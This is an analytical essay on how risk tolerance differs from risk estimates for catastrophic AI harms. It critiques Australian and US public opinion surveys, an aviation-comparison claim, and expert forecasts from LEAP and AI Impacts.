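# The gap between developer and public tolerance for AI risk

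## What risk tolerance is and how it differs from a risk estimate

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a person or organisation would accept for the benefits they expect. A risk estimate is how likely they think the harm is. The possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) range from a fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice to, in the view of many researchers, the death of a large part of humanity. The few companies that build the most capable AI models decide how much risk to take when they train and release one, and most of the people who could be harmed have no part in the decision. If the companies' tolerance is higher than the public's, they may release models at a level of risk that most people would refuse. Finding out whether it is higher requires separating each group's tolerance from its risk estimate.

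Suppose Ruth and Tomas both think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill at least a million people within ten years. Ruth would accept a chance of up to 10%, because she expects AI to cure diseases that kill far more people than that. Tomas would accept no more than 1%. Research on the odds will not make them agree on whether to go ahead unless it moves their shared estimate above 10%, or to 1% or less.

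Mei and Karl, by contrast, have the same risk tolerance but different estimates. Both would stop above 1%, but Mei puts the chance at 0.1% and Karl at 5%, so Mei would go ahead and Karl would not. Good evidence about the odds could end their dispute. Someone who saw only the four decisions would wrongly group Ruth with Mei and Tomas with Karl.

### Keeping the two apart

Risk managers set a risk tolerance and estimate risk in separate steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. An organisation first writes down how much risk it will accept, then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harms it has identified, and compares the two. If the estimate is too high, the organisation reduces the risk and estimates again. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers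 a method for the estimate only. Assessors place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, and the decision-maker weighs the result against separate acceptance criteria.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Its definition fits a firm risking its own money better than a company whose product could kill strangers, because other people would bear most of the harm from that product.

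Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial hazards, distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it lower if possible. They accept a risk when they will take it more or less as it is. Tolerance in this sense is the highest risk someone will put up with, and a person who tolerates a 1% risk may still want the company responsible to reduce it. A survey question about "acceptable" risk may therefore draw lower figures than one about "tolerable" risk.

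In practice, the estimate and the limit can distort each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance prevents this, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

Readers can also confuse a risk estimate with a risk tolerance. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures. The 10% line served only to compare the 24 results, and the experts were not asked what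 chance they would accept. The study also calls a 10% chance unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks, but that is a judgement about other people's limits, and the experts' answers do not establish it.

### Asking people and watching them

Stated tolerance is the tolerance that someone reports in answer to a survey question. Researchers can collect it from people who have no decision to make about AI, and for most of the public there is no other way to learn what risk they would accept. The answers can be unreliable because respondents face no consequences for them and few people have a good sense of the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

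Revealed tolerance is the risk tolerance an observer infers from what a person or company does. Some regulators have set limits for other industries in this way, by looking at the risks people already run in common activities such as driving. The observer also needs to know the person's or company's risk estimate, because if Ruth goes ahead, the observer learns only that her tolerance is at least as high as her estimate.

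The observer also has to know what Ruth thinks would happen if she stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the chance of "doom", including 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss of power, so the estimates are only roughly comparable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that Musk has indicated he takes part in the AI race because he believes it would go on without him. If so, the relevant quantity for his decision is the marginal risk, meaning the change in total risk that one actor's decision causes, given what others will do. The marginal risk may be far smaller than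 the total. Musk's decision to build AI is therefore evidence that he accepts the marginal risk, but it doesn't show whether he would accept a 10–30% chance of doom if he could stop everyone at once.

### Developers, experts and the public

A developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, or a person who works for one. An expert is a person with professional knowledge of AI or its risks, regardless of who employs them. The public is the general population.

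Studies of "experts" usually include some developers and many other people. Saeri and colleagues recruited from universities, industry, government and civil society, and sought people with knowledge of AI harms or experience in dealing with them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey series in which experts, the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with strong records in past forecasting contests) answer the same questions. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 57 were industry professionals. The others were computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff.

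Treating such a panel as a sample of developers would be a serious mistake here. Expertise mainly affects the risk estimate, while a developer's position affects the limit, because the developer may gain from a release and may have the power to order it. If the panel's industry members had a limit ten times higher than everyone else's, the difference could be completely invisible in the panel's median.

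The term "the public" also needs a careful definition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of an audience at Harvard University with those of AI researchers in 2023 on nearly the same question, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's was about 50% before the event began. Small changes in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are not the representative sample needed to measure the public's views.

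Developers are also members of the public. They and their families would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, and they receive the same fraudulent calls. A gap in tolerance between developers and the rest of the public must therefore come from something other than exposure to the risk, such as what developers gain on top of the shared benefits, or what they believe.

### A harm, a period and a population

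A tolerance of 1% means nothing until someone says 1% of what, by when, and for whom.

A risk tolerance depends on how the harm is defined. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people, but studies set different thresholds. Saeri and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world population, which is over 800 million people. Someone could tolerate a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and refuse a 0.1% chance of losing 800 million lives without contradiction. Estimates also depend on the definition. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of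 humanity within five years) from any cause by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction.

Everyday risk is the chance of ordinary harms such as fraud, lost work, privacy breaches, wrong advice or road accidents. These harms happen all the time, so a tolerance for them is an acceptable rate, such as a number of cases per year or per million uses.

Developers' own policies can fail to set a clear risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety framework 4% on this criterion, partly because the company rules out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase. The paper calls for a maximum level of risk for each domain, ideally stated as a probability and a severity.

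The population matters because an average over the wrong group hides the risk. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average chance of death of one in twenty million would be meaningless because nearly everyone counted does not hang-glide. The useful figure is the risk to people who do. Nuclear regulators can limit the population to people near a plant, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that for AI it may have to include the whole world, because companies offer their services everywhere.

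Periods differ from one field to another: aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Forecasts about AI often run to the end of the century. To compare such figures one has to convert them to a common period. Let *P* be the cumulative probability that the event happens at some point in *n* years, and *p* the probability in any one year. If *p* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through all *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That must equal 1 − *P*, which gives

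*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

A 10% chance over ten years is then about 1.05% a year. A 2% chance over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.027% a year, or 1 in 3,700. Plain division gives nearly the same answers when *P* is small, but not when it is large. For a 50% chance over ten years, division gives 5% a year, while the correct figure is 6.7%. The formula can also convert an annual chance into a total. A person who tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000 every year until 2100 tolerates a total chance of about 7%.

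Two risk estimates can look nearly identical but imply very different annual risks because they cover different periods. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave AI's dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which is about 4.7% a year. The 2022 tournament's estimate of 20% by 2100 is less than 0.3% a year. The two questions concern different harms and causes, so the difference in annual risk doesn't measure disagreement.

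The conversion assumes a constant annual risk, but the danger from AI may be concentrated in the few years when systems with some new ability first appear. A 10% risk over a decade could mean about 1% every year, or no risk for nine years and 10% in the tenth. Someone with a limit of 2% a year would accept every year of the first case, but not the tenth year of the second.

### One death and many deaths at once

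Two hazards can have the same expected number of deaths in the same population and period but differ in how likely they are to kill many people at once. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from a hazard in a given period, while societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people.

Suppose a country of 70 million faces two hazards. The first strikes people separately and gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of death every year, so it kills about 70 people a year. The second has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone at once. Each person's risk is the same under both hazards, and so is the long-run average of 70 deaths a year. A person who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either. Yet a society may live with the scattered deaths for decades and spend heavily to prevent the single event.

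HSE suggested in its nuclear document that because everyone has to die of something, people take many separate accidental deaths less seriously than one event that kills as many. A large accident also brings disruption, economic loss and fear, and raises questions about who was responsible. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) added that people dislike risks that are hard to judge by intuition, that threaten vulnerable groups, or that fall on some people while others benefit, and that a disaster can destroy trust in the institutions that should have prevented it. Some regulators include this aversion in their calculations. Dutch nuclear guidance, for example, divides the permitted probability by a hundred when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

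Extra aversion to accidents that kill fifty people rather than five is arguably a bias, and an expensive one if the money would have saved more lives on the roads. The aversion is easier to justify for larger events, because a count of deaths leaves out what happens to the survivors. After 70 separate deaths, the hospitals, courts and schools still work, and the country can learn from what went wrong. After an event that kills a tenth of humanity, much of that may be gone, and after extinction nobody remains to learn anything. HSE would have liked to put a value on all such losses, multiply each by its probability and add them up, but found no agreed way to do so.

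Catastrophic AI risk is societal risk in this sense. The risk people accept when they drive to work is therefore poor evidence of the risk they would accept from AI, even when each person's chance of death is the same.

### Where a gap can come from

Suppose someone values the benefits of going ahead at *B* and the loss in a catastrophe at *H*, in the same units, and weights each by its probability. If *P* is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead is worthwhile while (1 − *P*) × *B* is greater than *P* × *H*, which puts the limit on *P* at *B* / (*B* + *H*). A person for whom the catastrophe is 19 times as bad as the benefits are good has a limit of 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Few people reason so neatly, but the formula shows that two groups can have different limits because they value the benefits or the loss differently.

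Developers and the public may hold different estimates of the risk, as Mei and Karl do. In that case, developers who go ahead may be no more tolerant of risk than the public. They think the danger is smaller, so better evidence should narrow the gap.

They may value the benefits differently. LEAP's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers forecasters' views on longer lives and greater wealth from AI, and LEAP also explored how much people value the technology. Someone who expects a large share of these gains has a larger *B* than someone who expects to lose a job, so changing who receives the gains could change both limits.

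Developers and the public may also set different limits for the same odds and benefits. One group may give more weight to a catastrophe, or may refuse to average across outcomes when a loss is irreversible and falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Forecasts cannot settle this kind of disagreement because it is about values.

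## How much catastrophic risk the public says it would accept

Few surveys ask people for the highest chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Most ask whether AI is developing too fast or whether companies should pause, and the answers depend on people's risk estimates as well as their tolerance. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians in 2025, comes closer to measuring tolerance because some of its questions state how large the risk is.

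### The Australian survey

In a survey reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 94% of respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Eighty percent supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI development that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept AI that solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years but carried a 1% risk of catastrophe.

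Other answers show that most people favor caution, but not how much risk they would accept. When asked to choose, 72% said the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% said too little regulation worried them more than too much. A person could give both answers whether the highest risk they would accept was 5% or one in a million.

With 933 respondents, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, so "half" could be a small majority or a small minority of Australians. The 94% and 80% results are too lopsided for sampling error to matter. The choice of questions matters more than sampling error. Michael Noetel, a psychologist whose team built the survey, studies ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Noetel also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, according to the University of Queensland staff profile *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*.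 Many people in the effective altruism movement treat AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. This background is a reason to check the comparison Noetel draws from the answers, though not to doubt the answers themselves.

### Rebuilding the 4,000-fold figure

Commercial flying is the safety standard that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet. Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as commercial flying, and 30,000 times as risky if AI experts are right. The article doesn't show the calculation, but its inputs are that commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year and that forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%.

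Those two percentages match the medians for superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, known as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The XPT also collected estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. If one adds these, assumes a world population of 8 billion, and counts every catastrophe short of extinction as 800 million deaths, the minimum under the tournament's definition, the result comes very close to both of Noetel's multiples:

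| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from lesser catastrophes | 14 million | 72 million |
| Total expected deaths | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Per year, over 74 years | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
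| Divided by 150 aviation deaths a year | 4,000 | 28,000 |

Noetel may have calculated this slightly differently, but the article supports this calculation by comparing the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per aircraft, that is also 600,000 deaths a year.

The AI deaths in this calculation are expected deaths, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. The superforecasters' figures imply a 98% chance that no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, in which case the number of deaths would be zero. Aviation's 150 deaths are the number of people who die in a typical year. Dividing one figure by the other is reasonable for someone who cares only about averages, but people who object more strongly to many deaths at once would consider the AI risk worse than the multiple implies.

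About two-thirds of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. If every catastrophe killed only the minimum of 800 million people, the multiple would fall from 4,000 to about 1,500. The 4,000 figure therefore depends mostly on a forecast of an unprecedented event, and few forecasters could confidently defend the difference between 0.38% and zero.

The multiple also depends on the period chosen. The forecasts give a total chance by 2100, which the calculation spreads evenly over 74 years, although Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk. The risk this year could be close to zero. If all the risk fell within one decade, the multiple for that decade would be about 30,000, using the superforecasters' numbers.

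Noetel gives the risk of death from flying as 1 in 30 million per flight, which produces 150 deaths a year over 4.5 billion passenger journeys. That total is low partly because most people seldom fly, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, whether or not they used AI. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year gives each person an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000. That is 2,250 times the flying risk for someone who takes one flight a year, and about 22 times the risk for a business traveller who takes 100.

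The respondents probably didn't have any of these figures in mind either. "Safety standards" can mean certification, inspections and accident investigations, and a person could want all of these for AI without thinking of a death rate. Even those who did have a rate in mind may have meant the risk per use. Suppose an AI service had a billion conversations a day and one in 30 million of them led to a death. Its risk per conversation would match aviation's risk per flight, but it would kill about 12,000 people a year, 80 times as many as aviation does.

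On every one of these counts, superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI is well above the risk of flying, so the direction of Noetel's claim is right. But the 4,000 figure is a ratio of a forecast to an accident statistic, and it doesn't measure how much risk Australians accept.

### The half that did not refuse

The bargain over climate change and longer lives suggests a far higher limit on acceptable risk than the aviation question does. If half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, up to half may have been willing to accept it, though some were presumably undecided.

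By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of losing at least 800 million people by 2100 comes to 8 million expected deaths, or 108,000 a year, about 720 times the toll of commercial aviation. If respondents took "catastrophic" to mean extinction, the figure is 7,200 times, above the level Noetel presents as intolerable. If everyone who did not refuse the bargain would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both expected AI to be as safe as flying and accepted a risk hundreds of times higher.

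The apparent size of the gap also depends on which answer is used. Superforecasters estimate the risk at about 2%, which is twice what someone with a 1% limit would accept. The same survey can also support a 4,000-fold gap.

Counting the benefits removes part of the conflict, because the aviation question offered nothing in return for a higher risk. By the formula *B* / (*B* + *H*), someone with a limit of 1% sees the catastrophe as 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. Holding AI to aviation's total death toll means a limit of about 1 in 72,000 by 2100 for a catastrophe that kills 800 million, which implies that the catastrophe is about 72,000 times as bad as the benefits are good. The same person could consistently hold both limits if they valued an end to climate change and 20 more years of life about 700 times as much as whatever AI offers otherwise. Someone who thinks of AI as a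 way to write emails might do so. But it seems more likely that most people answered each question separately, without comparing the two.

Half of the respondents turned down the offer, even though it is excellent on purely selfish grounds. Suppose a 40-year-old expects to live another 40 years and thinks only of survival. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, a 1% chance of it would shorten this person's expected life by 0.4 years, while the promised benefits would add nearly 20 years. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children or of humanity as a whole, or they may not have believed that the benefits would arrive. Some people also refuse on principle to gamble with other people's lives. Which of these reasons applied can't be determined from yes-or-no answers.

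### Why the question format matters so much

Researchers have at least four ways to ask about risk tolerance, and each reveals something different.

The most obvious method is to ask people for the highest chance of a catastrophe they would accept. Researchers can compare the answers with risk estimates, but people tend to reply in whole percentages. Someone who wants practically no risk may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, without meaning that they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Someone else may write 0%, a standard that almost no activity can meet.

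Comparing AI with a known hazard, as SARA's aviation question does, lets people answer without having to state an acceptable risk as a number. However, the researcher's choice of hazard largely determines the answer. Most people would probably also agree that AI should be at least as safe as a lift or a children's toy, and each comparison would imply a different limit. People have little reason to ask for less safety when more appears to involve no trade-off.

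A trade-off question states a risk and a benefit, and respondents answer yes or no. This comes closest to the definition of risk tolerance because respondents must weigh one against the other. A single question shows only whether a person's limit is above or below the stated risk. To find the limit, researchers would have to ask some people about 1%, others about 0.1% and others about 0.001%. Mentioning 1% may also lead people to think it is a sensible figure to discuss.

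Delay questions measure how long people would wait for a given reduction in risk, not the highest risk they would accept. SARA's ten-year delay cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than about 22 times as bad as the wait (1 ÷ 0.045). Someone who would accept a 10% risk could support the delay because waiting seems to do little harm. Someone with a limit of 0.01% could also support it, because 0.5% is still far too high for them but better than 5%. The 80% support for the delay is therefore compatible with almost any tolerance.

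How bad a delay seems also depends on what people think they would be waiting for. If advanced AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a ten-year delay would mean that roughly 600 million people died before they could benefit, at the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year. A respondent who thought of that would consider the delay much worse than one who thought of slightly better chatbots.

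An experiment linked to the XPT shows how much the format of a question can change people's answers. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage, their median was 5%. When others were shown the odds of some familiar rare events and answered in the form "1 in *X*", their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. A probability of 5% feels low to someone who rarely uses percentages for unlikely events, while a list that includes deaths by lightning encourages people to place extinction among events with odds of one in many thousands or millions.

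The experiment concerned risk estimates, so it does not show that question format would shift tolerance as much. But people have the same difficulty with small probabilities in both kinds of question, so a limit of "1%" in one survey and "one in a million" in another may reflect the same attitude. A gap between tolerance and estimate is hard to interpret unless the researcher measured both in the same format. The 4,000-fold figure mixes formats, because it compares the public's answer to a question that used aviation as a reference point with forecasters' answers in percentages. Forecasters with good track records are presumably less swayed by format than the general public, although nobody's track record covers human extinction.

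### Polls on pausing and slowing down

Most polls ask people to choose between courses of action and don't mention probabilities. Several of these polls appeared in the United States in September 2026, when warnings about AI were in the news and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, had called for slower development.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. In the results, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). About a fifth chose neither.

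Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the month, offered four options instead of two. 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% thought they should slow down. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would probably choose a slowdown if that were an option.

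Support for a pause was higher a year earlier in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and published a well-known call for a pause in 2023. The poll's wording may explain much of the difference. "Until safety is proven" reassures respondents that the pause would end, and opposing such a pause means disagreeing with proving that something is safe. Public First's question also gave the case for continuing. The warnings of September 2026 came after the institute's poll, so if the questions had been equivalent, support for a pause would probably have risen rather than fallen.

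The most reliable figure on how the public views the pace of AI comes from a survey of randomly selected people rather than volunteers. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. Earlier that month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covered a different poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

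Large majorities choose caution when a poll question describes the downside only in general terms. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were against. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred speed at the risk of mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). "Slower" is a very mild downside compared with specific consequences that neither question included, such as waiting an extra decade for a cancer treatment or losing money from a pension fund.

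### Estimates hidden in the answers

A person who wants a pause may have a low tolerance for risk or a high estimate of it. The Public First poll asked about both, which makes it more useful than most, though numbers would have been better than the words it used. It found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause.

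Whether those people's tolerance is as high as it seems depends on what they meant by "moderate", a word one person uses for 1% and another for 30%. The question also set no time limit, since it asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity. Someone who expects the danger in the 2090s has less reason to stop today than someone who expects it in 2028.

Comparisons between voters have the same problem. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause, compared with 60% and 44% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters may be less willing to accept risk, but their greater support for a pause could come largely from their higher estimates of the risk.

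The share of people who expect a catastrophe varies widely with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. People can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, and even a one-in-a-million risk of it probably warrants concern. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 people, 25% said that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023.

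A better survey would ask each person to estimate the risk of a particular harm and to state the highest risk of it they would accept, over the same period and in the same format. Researchers could then count the people whose estimate exceeds their limit. They could also see whether those who want a pause would change their minds if they believed the danger was ten times smaller.

### Falling behind other countries

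Politicians mention losing the lead in AI to China more often than any other drawback of caution. When pollsters put this to the public, most respondents still choose caution.

Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

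Fox did not tell respondents that a careful approach would mean falling behind, so they could choose it and still hope to stay ahead. Change Research asked about the trade-off directly, so its majority is better evidence that voters would give something up for safety. But it presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and support might shrink if the loss were certain.

Americans care about leading in AI, but less than they care about keeping it under human control. A July 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that most think it is at least somewhat important for their country to be the world leader in developing AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.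 Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to sacrifice one for the other, but the difference in priority is large.

Questions about a national pause also don't specify what other countries would do. If China kept developing AI, a national pause might reduce the risk only slightly, so a person could oppose pausing alone but support a pause that bound every country. In the polls, that person would appear willing to accept the risk. Conversely, some supporters of a national pause may assume that other countries would join, so the polls could understate their willingness to accept risk.

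### What low salience says about tolerance

Catastrophic AI risk has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as a priority.

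By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI that highly must have had another reason, such as jobs.

Voters choose top issues partly by what they think a government can change and what affects them this year, so these voters' low ranking of AI doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may still rank it below the price of petrol because they see no way to prevent it, not because they accept a risk above 50%. The question as reported also gave no date, and voters tend to give extinction in the distant future less weight than next month's rent.

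A less flattering explanation is that many people who say extinction is likely may not believe it the way they believe their car needs repairs. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain cites abortion in the United States as a precedent, because polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument ran its poll before the public warnings of September 2026, so the issue may have become more important to voters since.

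Tests of campaign messages fit this explanation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children worked best. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own experience. All of these barriers could keep people from thinking about the risk, but none would make them more willing to accept it if they had to decide.

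Low public attention to AI risk is weak evidence of high tolerance and stronger evidence that the limits people state are unstable. A person who has hardly thought about a risk may accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in one question and demand that AI be as safe as an airliner in the next. Low attention also weakens the political effect of these answers. A government may lose very few votes by ignoring an 86% majority for safety standards if almost nobody in that majority votes on the issue, so developers can take risks well above the public's stated tolerance for a long time without much resistance.

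## What experts estimate and what they would accept

Experts have usually thought about AI risk for longer than the voters who answer polls, so the wording of a question should sway them less. They have published many estimates of the risk but very few limits on how much they would accept. The best available figures for acceptable risk come from people who work in national security, few of whom are developers.

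### Experts expect more harm than the public does

Experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions in the LEAP surveys, so the results are easier to compare than those of separate polls. In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), LEAP asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

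Both groups of forecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

On this question, the public expects less harm than experts do. If everyone would accept at most the same chance of such an event, say 50% by 2050, the typical expert would think the risk too high and the typical member of the public would think it tolerable. So if the public turns out to have a stricter limit than experts, higher estimates can't simply explain it. The difference would have to come from what each group stands to gain or how it weighs the harm.

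This reasoning applies to accidents that kill dozens of people, but it may not apply to a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. LEAP's summary gives no figure from the public for such a catastrophe. People who know little about a technology could easily think small accidents are unlikely and still fear a catastrophe on that scale.

Experts and superforecasters also disagree more about the worst outcomes than about accidents. In Wave 9, superforecasters thought the smaller event slightly more likely than experts did, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament their estimate of an AI catastrophe was about a sixth of the experts'. They seem to disagree about how far the damage would spread, although the two sets of answers are four years apart.

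### How much the pace of progress matters

For the larger catastrophe, LEAP asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within any five-year span. Forecasters answered separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and for one in which it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

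| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In that scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

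Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to faster progress leaving less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

The slow-progress figures assume that AI development continues. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique of an earlier wave, called even the slowest of the panel's scenarios "extremely aggressive". On that view, the estimate of 2% by 2100 applies to a world that already has powerful AI, and the full effect of slowing down could be larger than fivefold.

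These estimates depend on the pace of AI progress, so whether the risk exceeds a person's limit can depend on it too. Someone who would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 could agree with every median estimate in the table and be content with slow progress but oppose rapid progress. That person would be objecting to the pace, which developers partly control. A single "probability of catastrophe" hides this distinction because it averages over the slow and rapid scenarios.

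### The survey of AI authors and the argument about its wording

Before LEAP, the best-known source of expert opinion was a series of surveys of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research organisation. Fortune (2026) was still citing the 2022 survey in September 2026. In that survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

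*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the largest survey in the series, conducted in 2023. They invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 of them answered the question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and their mean estimate was 16.2% and their median 5%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

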